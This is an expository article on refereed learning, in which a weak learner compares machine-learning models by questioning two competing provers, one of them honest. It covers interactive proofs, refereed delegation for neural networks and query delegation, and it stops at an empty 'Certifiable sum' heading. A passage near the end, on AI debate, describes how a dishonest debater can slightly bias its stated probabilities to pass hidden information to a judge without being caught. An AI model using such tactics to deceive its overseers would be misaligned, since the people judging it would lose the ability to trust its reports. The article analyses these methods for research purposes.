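# Refereed Learning: Learning About Models from Two Competing Provers, One of Them Honest

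## How a weak checker can use a stronger party it does not trust

Refereed learning is a setting in theoretical computer science in which a party with few resources judges machine-learning models by questioning two stronger parties that contradict each other. At least one is honest, but the weak party does not know which. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) defined the setting and gave its first protocols. Its motivating case comes from biology.

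A researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact, and she wants to keep the one that is more accurate for the proteins she works on. Predictions cost her almost nothing. AlphaFold, the best-known system of this kind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, from Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, offers more than 260 million of these predictions for free.

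To find out how two proteins really interact, a researcher often has to synthesise them, purify them and image them by cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which photographs frozen molecules with a beam of electrons. The imaging alone involves checking the sample's purity, freezing it, screening the frozen samples for the best conditions and then collecting large data sets (Zafar, 2026, *Breaking barriers using cryo-EM*). Users often have to repeat earlier steps. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues used AlphaFold to predict about 8,000 protein pairs from human-relevant viruses with high confidence. They sorted the contact surfaces into 1,598 groups, and 471 of these had no detectable likeness to any surface in the public archive of experimental structures, so nobody can look up the true answer for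 them.

### Proof by questioning

The researcher could get help from a better-equipped party, such as a company with its own laboratory and a large computing cluster, but that company may have built one of the two models. Computer scientists have studied this sort of dependence since the 1980s under the name of interactive proofs. An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover has great computing power (unlimited, in the usual definition) and tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has little computing power, asks the questions and decides whether to accept. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, stresses the "distrustful attitude" behind the idea, since a verifier that trusted the prover would need no proof.

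Arora and Barak (2007) give an everyday example in *Computational Complexity*. Marla tells Arthur that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours the two drinks into unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. Marla then tastes both and names them. They do this 50 times. If Marla can taste the difference, she gets every round right. Otherwise she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 50 times in a row is 1 in 2^50, or about one in a quadrillion. So 50 correct rounds convince Arthur that Marla can taste the difference, even if he can't.

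Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true statement. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can get the verifier to accept a false one, except with small probability. Arora and Barak's formal definition requires only that the verifier accept true statements with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3, but repeating the protocol can make the errors much less likely. For example, Goldreich notes that if a prover can fool the verifier with probability at most 1/2 in each run, k runs reduce the chance of being fooled to at most 2^−k.

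Arthur's random choices matter as much as the repetition. If Marla could predict where he puts the Coke, she could pass without tasting anything. More generally, if the verifier uses no randomness, the prover can work out every question beforehand and hand over a list of answers, so the conversation achieves no more than a written proof would.

In refereed learning, the verifier is called the learner because it learns something about the models. Its goal is to find out how well a model matches the world, which the standard methods for checking a powerful computer's work do not establish. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) explains why with the example of a client who pays a company to train a model. Cryptographic protocols can assure the client that the company ran the training program as promised. But the company may have trained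 on skewed data, and even a correct run on good data can produce a poor model, so somebody still has to compare the model's outputs with the truth.

### Ways of reaching an unknown function

The ground truth f is the function that gives the correct answer for every input, and h₀ and h₁ are the two candidate models. An input is a string of d bits, so there are 2^d possible inputs. This number is enormous for proteins, since a chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds possible at each position, takes about 433 bits to write down.

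No learner can go through every input, so it matters a great deal how the learner can access these functions. With a query, the learner chooses an input and receives the function's value there. Querying the ground truth means choosing a protein and having the experiment run on it. A labelled sample is a random input together with its true value, like a record drawn at random from an archive of past experiments. An unlabelled sample is the random input alone, so producing it requires no experiment.

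Random inputs come from a distribution D, which determines how much each input counts. In the protein case, the researcher chooses D herself and gives more weight to the proteins she studies. Given any input, the probability mass function of D returns the probability of drawing it.

Rare inputs show the difference between sampling and querying. Suppose the two models differ on a single protein, which carries one billionth of the total weight. A learner that can only draw samples will need about a billion draws to find it. The difficulty is knowing which protein to ask about, because a learner that already knows needs only one query to f to see which model is right and one query to the probability mass function to see how much weight the protein carries.

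A learner can study a black-box model only by querying it. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced a system called IsoDDE and stated that it more than doubles the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on a hard benchmark for how proteins bind small molecules. The system is proprietary, and according to Scientific American its 27-page technical report offers little insight into how to achieve similar results. An outsider with query access could submit a molecule and read the prediction, but could not examine the code or the trained weights. To answer a question about the whole model, such as how often it disagrees with a rival, the outsider would have to query many inputs one at a time. Publishing the code might not help much, because the properties of a large neural network are usually hard to work out from its description. Canetti and colleagues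 call any model with this difficulty a black box.

### Loss, and two ways of being nearly right

The loss of a model is the average distance between its answers and the true ones. Formally, it is the expected value of ℓ(f(x), h(x)) for an input x drawn from D, where ℓ measures how far apart two answers are. The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which sets ℓ to 0 when the answers are the same and to 1 when they differ. The loss is then the probability that the model is wrong on an input drawn from D. If the models only predict whether two proteins bind, a zero-one loss of 0.05 means the model has a 5% chance of being wrong about a pair drawn from D.

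A learner with limited resources cannot always find the better model, so its guarantee allows for some error. With an additive error of η, the chosen model's loss exceeds the better model's by at most η. With a multiplicative error of 1+ε, the chosen model's loss is at most 1+ε times the better model's. In either case, the learner may also fail to meet the bound with a small probability β.

If two models have losses of 0.000001 and 0.000002, an additive error of 0.01 lets the learner choose either one at random, because their losses differ by only a millionth. A multiplicative error of 1.1 requires a loss of at most 0.0000011, which only the better model meets. With poor models, the additive guarantee can be stricter. If the losses are 0.30 and 0.32, an additive error of 0.01 rules out the worse model, while a multiplicative error of 1.1 permits any loss up to 0.33. If the better model is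 perfect, the learner must return a perfect model under any multiplicative guarantee, because any multiple of zero is zero.

Over a billion uses, a model that errs once in a million makes about 1,000 mistakes, while one that errs twice in a million makes about 2,000. Canetti and colleagues point to medical prediction and finance as fields where such differences matter. They also argue that comparing ratios can give developers a stronger incentive to improve. Suppose two developers compete to have their models chosen, and the learner cannot tell losses apart when they differ by η or less. A developer whose model has reached a loss of η already has at least an even chance of winning and gains nothing by improving it further. If the learner can instead compare the ratio of the losses, a developer who can reach zero loss has a reason to do so, at least if the extra computation is not a concern.

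### What the learner pays when it works alone

The obvious way to compare two models needs no prover. The learner draws m random inputs, queries f, h₀ and h₁ on each, and keeps the model that made fewer mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent random draws falls from its expected value, gives the required size of m. For each model, the share of mistakes in the sample differs from the true loss by η/4 or more with probability at most 2·exp(−mη²/8). If both estimates are off by less than η/4, their errors together shift the comparison by less than η/2, too little to reverse a true gap of η.

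Solving for m, with the failure probability split between the two models, gives (8/η²)·ln(4/β). The cost therefore grows like 1/η²: halving the error quadruples the number of experiments. For a failure probability of 5 percent, the formula gives these figures:

| Additive error η | Experiments |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 3,500 |
| 0.01 | about 350,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 35 trillion |

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so the last figure is too pessimistic for nearly perfect models, whose losses are almost always zero and therefore vary little. Even so, if the learner runs 10,000 experiments on the two models with losses of one and two in a million, there is about a 97% chance that neither makes a mistake, which leaves the learner no basis for choosing between them. After a million experiments, it can expect one mistake from the better model and two from the worse, but chance could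 easily reverse that order. A reliable comparison takes around ten million experiments, which is infeasible with cryo-EM.

The learner can run fewer experiments by ignoring inputs on which the two models agree. There, the models are either both right or both wrong, so these inputs add the same amount to both losses. The learner draws unlabelled samples, queries the models on them, which takes little effort, and experiments only on inputs where they disagree. If the guarantee allows a multiplicative error of 1+ε on top of the additive η, about (1 + 1/ε²)/η draws are enough. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, that means about 10,000 draws but only about 100 experiments, ignoring constant factors.

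This does save laboratory work, but the number of inputs the learner must draw still has η in its denominator. If η is one millionth, the learner has to draw about 100 million inputs to find enough disagreements. A purely multiplicative guarantee requires η to be zero, and as η approaches zero, the required number of draws grows past 2^d, the total number of possible inputs.

A learner that chooses its inputs cleverly can still need a huge number of queries. Canetti and colleagues prove this with two models that look only at the same j bits of the input and agree except when those bits form one secret pattern. A coin toss decides which model is the ground truth. With all inputs equally likely, that model has a loss of zero and the other has a loss of 2^−j. Until the learner queries an input with the secret pattern, the answers are the same whichever way the coin landed, so it can only guess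 which model is better. To be right with probability 2/3, it has to try about a third of all 2^j patterns, which is about 370 billion queries for j = 40.

A prover with enough computing power can find inputs on which two models disagree, and the learner can then test the models there. But a dishonest prover could show only the disagreements that favour its own model. Canetti and colleagues therefore add a competing prover and assume that at least one of the two is honest. When the provers contradict each other, the learner can use the contradiction to find a single point to check. For the zero-one loss, one query to the ground truth is then enough to choose, with high probability, a model whose loss is within a factor of 1+ε of the better model's.

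## Two opposed provers and a computation everyone can read

The assumption that at least one prover is honest goes back to *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990), presented at a cryptography conference in 1988. The paper compares the verifier to a judge who hears two lawyers give conflicting accounts of a case. Both lawyers have studied every detail, and the judge has little time. One lawyer wants the judge to learn the facts because they favour his client, while the other will lose if the judge learns them. Feige and colleagues asked what the judge can find out without knowing which lawyer is which.

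Their answer uses a board game between White and Black that always ends after a moderate number of moves. The verifier wants to know which player can force a win from a given position. It cannot work this out alone, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves, so it asks both provers. If they agree, the answer is right, since one of them is honest. If they disagree, the verifier makes them play. The prover who backed White chooses White's moves, the prover who backed Black chooses Black's, and the verifier only checks that the moves are legal. The honest prover has picked the side that can force a win and plays it perfectly, so the winner of this one game is the player the verifier was looking for.

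Games of this kind are among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input's length, however long it takes. The verifier can translate any other problem in PSPACE into such a game, so the method covers them all. The verifier also needs no coin tosses, because the honest prover finds the weak points in a false claim. With a single prover, the verifier would have to look for them with random questions.

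The method also works with more than two provers. The verifier picks two that disagree, runs the game between them, discards the loser and repeats until the remaining provers agree. Among a hundred provers, one honest prover is enough, whereas a majority vote would need 51 honest ones.

Feige and colleagues also proved that the verifier cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE, even with secret coin tosses, if the provers speak over a shared channel and the dishonest one hears the honest one's message before choosing its own. They left open what a verifier can do if it talks to each prover in private. Feige and Kilian answered this in *Making Games Short* (1997). According to Kol and Raz's summary in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014), the verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with one round of private questions and answers, and exactly those in EXP,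 the problems a computer can solve in exponential time, with polynomially many rounds. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Koller and Megiddo with proving that the verifier cannot decide problems outside EXP.

### Provers that cooperate

Also in 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs, which make different assumptions about the provers. The provers are on the same side, and all of them may be lying, but they cannot talk to each other once the questions begin. The verifier can therefore compare their answers, as police do with suspects questioned in separate rooms.

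| Provers | What the verifier relies on | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| One, many rounds | its own random questions | PSPACE |
| Two competing, one round | one prover is honest | PSPACE |
| Two competing, many rounds | one prover is honest | EXP |
| Two cooperating | the provers cannot communicate | NEXP |

NEXP contains EXP. It consists of the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

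If cooperating provers could communicate secretly, the verifier's method would fail because they could coordinate their answers. Secret communication would not matter in the board game, where both provers see every move anyway. The game fails if both provers are dishonest, because they can give the same false answer at the start and never have to play.

### Provers that real computers can play

The provers in these results have unlimited computing power, but a client who rents servers needs a protocol in which the honest prover does little more than run the program. Kol and Raz gave such a protocol for Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates. Two provers disagree about whether a circuit outputs 0 or 1, and the honest prover's work grows only polynomially with the number of gates.

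If the circuit has s gates and is t layers deep, a protocol with r rounds exchanges about t^(1/r) bits, multiplied by a power of log s. For a circuit a million layers deep, t^(1/r) is 1,000,000 with one round, 1,000 with two rounds and 100 with three. An earlier protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum needs only one prover, but its number of rounds and its communication grow in proportion to t. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, independently found a similar one-round protocol for two or more servers. Its guarantee holds even against a server with unlimited computing power.

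*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), by the same three researchers, gives a simpler method that handles any efficient program. They call the general approach refereed delegation. A client sends the same program and input to two servers and accepts the result if their answers match. If the answers differ, the client looks for the point where the two runs diverge.

A program is a sequence of steps, each of which turns the current state of the machine (the contents of its memory and registers) into the next state. The servers began in the same state and ended in different ones, so at some step they must have gone from the same state to different states. Since the program is deterministic, at most one server can have carried out that step correctly.

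States can be very large, so the servers send hashes of them. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that give the same string. A server that has sent the hash of one state therefore cannot later pass off a different state as the one it hashed.

Suppose the program takes a million steps, and the dishonest server's run goes wrong at step 700,001. The search goes like this:

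| Hashes after step | Result | The break lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | match | 500,000 and 1,000,000 |
| 750,000 | differ | 500,000 and 750,000 |
| 625,000 | match | 625,000 and 750,000 |
| 687,500 | match | 687,500 and 750,000 |
| 718,750 | differ | 687,500 and 718,750 |

Each round halves the interval, and 2^20 is slightly more than a million, so about 20 rounds leave a single step. The servers agree on the state after step 700,000 and disagree on the state after step 700,001. The client obtains the few values that step 700,001 reads, checks them against the agreed hash, and carries out the step itself, the only one of the million it has to redo. For a program with a billion steps, the search would take 30 rounds.

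A dishonest server might try to confuse the search by later returning to the correct state, so that the hashes match again for a while. The search still works, because the client needs only one place where agreement turns into disagreement, and the halving always finds one.

The 2013 journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation*, describes a prototype called Quin, which applies the method to ordinary Windows programs. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum tested it on live cloud servers and found it efficient for both the servers and the client.

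### Disputes over neural networks

Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism, which rely on payments to keep participants honest, settle disputes with this kind of search. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted it to the training and use of neural networks. A single server could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network with 125 million parameters, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes.

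The state of a neural network in training consists of its weights and the optimiser's records, which can fill many gigabytes. Hashing it takes about 15 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which is too slow to do after every training step. In Verde, the servers therefore save only a limited number of checkpoints. If their final results differ, they send the client the hashes of all these checkpoints at once, and the client finds the first one that differs. The servers then rerun the stretch of training just before it and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. With 100 checkpoints each time, a million training steps take three rounds of messages instead of 20, and the servers repeat only about 1% of the training. With 20 checkpoints, they repeat a little over 5%, but storing the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred gigabytes instead of a few terabytes.

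The client could now redo the disputed training step, but even a single step may need more memory than it has. So the search continues inside the step, which consists of operators such as matrix multiplications. Each server lists the operators in a fixed order, with hashes of each one's inputs and outputs. The client checks that each list is consistent with the hash the server gave earlier for the end of the step, so that neither server can change its claims partway through. Then it looks for the first entry on which the lists differ.

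If the servers name different operators, the client checks its own description of the network. If they disagree about the operator's inputs, the client can tell who is right from the hashes they have already agreed on. The client has to run the operator itself only if the servers agree on the operator and its inputs but not on its output. This takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the whole model.

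All of this assumes that two honest servers get exactly the same numbers, but on different hardware they often don't. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000 after rounding, so the total is 0. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many parallel threads, and different GPU models split them differently. A rounding difference could therefore lead a client to conclude that an honest server cheated.

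Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps to fix the order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. RepOps lets the processor work on many entries at once, but it adds up each entry's terms one after another, always in the same order. The cost is speed, since the processor can no longer divide up the work as it likes. They measured the extra running time against PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework, with Nvidia's own optimised routines:

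| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 (16 GB) | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Since two servers do the same work, training the 1-billion-parameter model on the larger GPU takes about 3.3 times as much compute as one ordinary run, far less than a cryptographic proof would take. But RepOps, as Arun and colleagues tested it, works only in 32-bit arithmetic and on one GPU at a time. Developers usually train large models on many GPUs and often in lower precision. Arun and colleagues left training on many GPUs to future work. They also warn that the servers must be unlikely to collude or fail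 together, as might happen if both rented machines from the same data centre.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search to a single neuron. Its protocol covers only the use of a trained model. All parties hold a commitment to the model's weights, a short string that works like a hash but lets a server prove the value of any single weight. Each server lists every neuron's output, placing each neuron after the ones that feed into it, and attaches to each output a hash of all the outputs before it. If the servers' entries match at some point in the list, all earlier entries match too, so the halving search ends at the first neuron on which they differ. The servers then reveal that neuron's inputs and their weights, and the client recomputes its output.

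The same paper's main protocol uses only one server. The client checks the neurons along randomly chosen paths through the network. This can expose a server that ran a substantially different model, but it does not prove that the output is exactly right. With two servers, one of them honest, the client always accepts the correct output, provided nobody can break the hash function.

### Why the search does not find the better model

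Suppose the researcher with the two protein models has two servers run one of the models and uses Verde to settle any dispute between the servers. She can then be sure that she receives the model's actual prediction, but that prediction may still be wrong about the proteins.

Canetti and colleagues point out that refereed delegation is meant for fully specified, deterministic computations whose input the verifier can read in full. Verde's client supplies the network's structure, its initial weights and the training data, so the client knows what every step should do. But a researcher who can only query a proprietary model has no list of steps to search. The ground truth has no code either, so if two provers disagree about whether two proteins bind, the researcher has to run the experiment.

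She can do that once, but to compute a model's loss directly, a server would need the true answer for every input that has nonzero weight. Checking that the server added up these answers correctly would not show that the answers were true.

The protocol of Kol and Raz does not solve the researcher's problem, even though its verifier reads only one value. That value comes from an encoded version of the input, the low-degree extension. This is a polynomial that matches the original values at certain points and fills in the rest, so its value at a random point generally depends on every original value. A client who holds the input can compute such a value quickly. The researcher does not hold the input, which would be the table of all true answers, so computing one value of the encoding would generally take 2^d experiments.

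## Refereed learning defined, with its simplest protocol

Canetti and colleagues define the guarantee of refereed learning by the quality of the learner's final output, ρ, because there may be no program to check.

A function called the score measures how bad ρ is, given the ground truth f, the models and the distribution D. Another function, the target, gives the score the learner is trying to reach. It depends on f, the models and D, but not on ρ. A refereed learning protocol must ensure that

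score ≤ α · target + η

with probability at least 1 − β. The factor α, which is at least 1, sets the multiplicative slack, η sets the additive slack, and β is the failure probability.

The definition covers any number of models and many kinds of task. If the learner wants to estimate the loss of a single model, for example, the score can be the distance between ρ and the true loss, and the target can be zero. The learner's estimate may then be off by at most η, and α makes no difference.

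To choose between h₀ and h₁, the learner outputs a single bit, so ρ is 0 or 1. The score is the loss of the chosen model, and the target is the smaller of the two losses. Writing L(h) for the loss of a model h, the condition becomes

L(h_ρ) ≤ α · min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η.

Suppose α is 1.1, η is 0.01 and the better model has a loss of 0.05. The chosen model's loss may then be at most 0.065. If the other model has a loss of 0.06, the learner may choose either, but if its loss is 0.07, the learner must choose the better one, except with probability β. A purely additive guarantee sets α to 1, and a purely multiplicative one sets η to 0. Only values of β below 1/2 are interesting, since tossing a coin picks the better model half the time.

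The definition also gives each of the three parties an access rule, which specifies the functions it may query and those it may only sample. For example, the provers might be allowed to query the ground truth freely while the learner gets only random labelled samples. Changing these rules can make an easy task impossible.

The definition doesn't limit how many queries to f the learner makes, how long each party computes or how many bits they exchange, so a learner that ignored both provers and ran every experiment itself would satisfy it. A protocol is more useful the smaller these quantities are.

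### Either prover may be the honest one

The guarantee must hold whether prover 0 or prover 1 is honest, no matter what the other prover does. The dishonest prover may have unlimited computing power and may know every detail of the protocol.

The failure probability is taken only over the random choices of the learner and the honest prover and the random draws of inputs, not over which prover is honest. The protocol must therefore work whichever prover is honest. A learner that always believes prover 0 can fail every time when prover 1 is the honest one. Knowing that nine laboratories in ten are honest would not help, because the protocol must also work with the one that is not.

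The learner does not have to identify the dishonest prover. If that prover answers every question truthfully, the learner may never find out which one it is, but this does no harm.

The provers also don't have to own the models they defend, or defend a model at all. They could be independent laboratories with no stake in the result. If they are the companies that built h₀ and h₁, the honest one may have built the worse model, and its truthful answers will then lead the learner to choose its rival's. The assumption is therefore quite demanding for companies, since one of them must tell the truth even when doing so loses it the contract. An honest prover must also carry out its instructions without error, so a well-meaning laboratory that mislabels one protein does not meet the definition.

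### Query delegation

Canetti and colleagues' simplest tool is refereed query delegation, which lets the learner query the ground truth at most once. Whenever the learner would have queried the ground truth, it asks both provers instead. If their answers match, the learner accepts the answer. The first time they differ, the learner queries the ground truth and from then on believes only the prover that was right.

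With protein pairs, a run might begin like this:

| Pair | Prover 0 | Prover 1 | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | binds | binds | accepts "binds" |
| 2 | does not bind | does not bind | accepts "does not bind" |
| 3 | binds | does not bind | runs the experiment, finds that the pair binds, and drops prover 1 |
| 4 | does not bind | binds | accepts "does not bind" from prover 0 |

Every answer the learner accepts is correct. Before the first disagreement, both provers give the same answer, which must be true because one of them is honest. At the first disagreement, only the honest prover's answer matches the experiment, so the learner can identify that prover and use only its answers from then on. One experiment is therefore enough for a list of any length, and the learner needs none if the provers never disagree.

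A dishonest prover gains nothing by lying here. The honest prover answers the same question truthfully, so the first lie produces a disagreement. The learner's experiment then ends the liar's influence over all later answers.

In query delegation, the learner only has to compare two answers at a time. It doesn't need a halving search like the one in refereed delegation, because true answers about different proteins don't depend on one another.

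The method works inside any protocol in which the learner queries a deterministic function. It doesn't increase the failure probability, and each delegated query adds only one query per prover and a little communication. The learner can delegate its queries to f, both models and the probability mass function of D, and still make only one query in total, because a lie about any of them exposes the same dishonest prover.

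If the provers merely compete and neither is guaranteed to be honest, the one that was right at the first disagreement could start lying once the learner has rejected its rival. Canetti and colleagues note that one more query solves this problem. At the end, the learner asks the rejected prover to point out a false answer its rival gave, then checks that answer itself.

### When the true answer varies

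The argument works only if the ground truth is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same question, but those answers don't have to be correct. If an expert always makes the same mistake on a question, the honest prover reports the mistaken answer, the learner's check confirms it, and delegation still works. The learner then gets the model that agrees best with the expert, mistakes included.

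Human judgment often varies, however. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models it as a stochastic oracle, which draws each answer independently at random, even when the same question is repeated. Canetti and colleagues' general definition allows such a ground truth, but their proof of query delegation does not.

Suppose that 80% of experts would answer "yes" to each question on the learner's list. The honest prover follows its instructions by asking one expert and reporting the answer, so it says "no" a fifth of the time. A dishonest prover that knows which answer most experts favor can say "yes" every time. On average, the two first disagree at the fifth question. The learner then asks an expert of its own. With probability 80%, that expert says "yes" and the learner drops the honest prover. The dishonest prover then supplies all the remaining labels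 and can make the worse model win. The learner therefore fails about 80% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose a model at random.

Disagreement on this scale is realistic. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. If two provers each asked one expert about every pair, then even if both provers were honest, they would typically disagree within the first three or four pairs.

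One remedy is to define the true answer as the one most experts would give. That answer is fixed, so an honest prover can report it every time, but the learner can no longer check it by asking one person. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) suggests rephrasing the question or taking the majority answer of several people. If experts split 80 to 20, the majority of nine randomly chosen experts is wrong only about 2% of the time. But the dishonest prover can choose where to disagree, and it will look for a question on which experts are almost evenly split. If they split 51 to 49, the learner needs to ask about 6,800 of them to reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 5%.

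Chen and colleagues' suggestion is meant for robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. Comparing two models' mistake counts over 10,000 labels is robust unless the counts are very close. Query delegation is not robust, because a single wrong check makes it take all later labels from the dishonest prover.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, faced the same difficulty in AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Their judge needs to check only one disputed step when human judgment is deterministic. If human judgment varies, one debater states the probability that a person would say yes. In their example, a debater claims there is a 3/4 chance that a human rater would find a flaw in a certain study. If the opponent disputes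 this, the judge asks many raters and checks whether about 3/4 of them do.

The same change would repair query delegation. Both provers would report the probability of a yes, which stays the same even when individual answers vary. The learner would then sample human answers at the first question where the reports differ by more than a set tolerance. The number of samples depends on the tolerance and the permitted chance of error, but not on how many questions the provers answer.

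The number of samples can still be large. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, it grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly small changes in human judgment affect the final result. Even when K is 1, their formula gives about 20 million samples, although they chose its constants to make a proof work, not to keep the number low.

A dishonest prover can also exploit a tolerance. Holland and colleagues analysed this debate protocol and found that a debater can bias its stated probabilities slightly without hurting its chance of winning. They worry that these biases can carry hidden information to the judge, in an amount that can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a comparison of models, a small bias in the same direction on every question could change which model wins.

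To guarantee an additive error of η, the learner would have to keep the tolerance below about η. Estimating a probability that precisely takes on the order of 1/η² human answers, which is as many as the learner would need without provers. No check can avoid this in the worst case. Suppose that h₀ always answers yes and h₁ always answers no, and that on every question either 50.5% or 49.5% of experts would say yes. The two models' losses then differ by 0.01, and which model is better depends on which figure is right. Prover 0 claims 50.5% and prover 1 claims 49.5%, and each behaves exactly as an honest prover would if its figure were true, so the learner can't tell from their messages which one is honest. It has to ask experts, and it needs about 27,000 answers to be right 95% of the time.

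The savings from query delegation therefore depend on how strongly experts agree about the ground truth. A handful of human judgments can replace the single check if every question has a clear majority answer, but two provers may save the learner no human judgments if experts are nearly evenly split on everything.

### Choosing a model with an additive error

When the ground truth is deterministic, query delegation turns the obvious way of comparing two models into a refereed learning protocol. The learner draws m random inputs from D and sends them to both provers, who label them. If the labels differ, the learner settles the first disagreement by querying the ground truth itself. Either way, it then has a correct label for every input. It runs h₀ and h₁ on the same inputs and picks the model that made fewer mistakes.

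Since all the labels are correct, m is the same as for a learner working alone, on the order of 1/η². For η = 0.01, ignoring constants, each prover labels about 10,000 inputs and the learner labels one. A protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues needs only one prover, but its learner must obtain about 1/η labels itself, or 100 in this example.

The learner samples from D and queries f and both models. The provers only need to query f, and they don't need to see the models or know what the learner wants the labels for. Sending each prover 10,000 chains of 100 amino acids takes about half a megabyte.

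Each prover has to label every input, so the three parties together run slightly more than twice as many experiments as the learner would have run alone. The protocol makes sense if the provers can label inputs far more easily than the learner can, for example because they own automated laboratories or large archives of past results.

### Fewer labels with a mixed error

The provers can do much less work if the learner accepts a multiplicative error of 1+ε on top of the additive η, because they then label only inputs on which the models disagree. The protocol goes as follows:

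1. The learner draws t random inputs from D and queries both models on each.
2. It keeps the first m inputs on which the models disagree. If it finds fewer than m, it picks a model by tossing a coin.
3. It obtains the true labels of these m inputs by query delegation.
4. It picks the model that made fewer mistakes on them.

The coin toss is safe because, for a suitable t, the learner is likely to find enough disagreements to avoid the toss if the disagreement set S has weight greater than η. If S has weight at most η, the two losses differ by at most η, so either choice meets the guarantee.

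The number of labels, m, does not depend on η. To see why, suppose the models give yes-or-no answers and h₁ has more than 1+ε times the loss of h₀. On every input in S, exactly one model is wrong. The inputs outside S add the same amount to both losses, so leaving them out cannot lower the ratio of h₁'s loss to h₀'s. Within S, h₁ must therefore be wrong more than 1+ε times as often as h₀, so it is wrong on more than (1+ε)/(2+ε) of the weight in S.

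For ε = 0.1, that share is about 52.4%, compared with less than 47.6% for h₀. The learner needs about 2,600 labels to distinguish 52.4% from an even split with a failure probability of 5%, however small η is. In general, m grows as (1 + 1/ε²)·log(1/β). Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 requires about 100 labels from each prover, compared with 10,000 in the additive protocol with η = 0.01.

The additive error η affects only t, the number of inputs the learner has to draw. Canetti and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about t, which grows as 1/η in the proposition but is set to 2m/η² in the protocol below it. With m = 100 and η = 0.01, 2m/η² is two million draws, while 2m/η would be 20,000.

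The extra factor of 1/η comes from the proof, which uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that the learner finds enough disagreements. The bound from this inequality does not depend on how rare the events are, so it is weak when they are rare. The multiplicative Chernoff bound is better suited to rare events. It guarantees that if independent trials produce μ events on average, the chance of seeing μ/2 or fewer is at most e^(−μ/8).

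Suppose the learner draws only 2m/η inputs. If the worse model's loss breaks the guarantee, it exceeds the better model's by more than η, so S has a weight of more than η and the learner expects more than 2m disagreements. By the Chernoff bound, it finds fewer than m with probability at most e^(−m/4). For m = 100, this is less than one in ten billion. In general, it is at most β/2 when m is at least 4·ln(2/β), which the protocol's choice of m ensures if its constant is large enough. The stated count is therefore correct, and the printed protocol draws far more inputs than it needs.

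The proposition gives the correct number of prover queries to f, (1 + 1/ε²) log(1/β), because the provers label only the m inputs that the learner has kept. Canetti and colleagues make a smaller slip in their introduction to these protocols, where they put the number at about 1/(ε²η) + 1/η.

Even the better count has η in its denominator, so a purely multiplicative guarantee requires some other way of drawing random inputs from S.

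## Certifying sums and random samples over a huge set of inputs

Suppose each input has 100 bits and the two models differ on 2^40 (about a trillion) of them. A random input then falls in the disagreement set S with probability 2^−60. A learner that drew a billion random inputs per second would wait more than 36 years, on average, to find one in S. A prover that knew S could not practically send the whole set either, because the list would be about 14 terabytes.

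If the learner asked the provers to pick random members of S, each would send a different list, and query delegation could not settle the dispute. A dishonest prover could still send only disagreements that favour the worse model, because the learner cannot tell by looking at an input whether it was picked at random.

Canetti and colleagues solve this by having the learner make the random choice, so the provers only have to answer questions with one right answer. If S has N members and every input counts equally, the learner can draw a random number i from 1 to N and ask for the i-th member of S in alphabetical order. To do this, it has to know N and check that exactly i − 1 members of S come before the input it receives, and both counts are sums over all 2^100 inputs.

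### Certifiable sum

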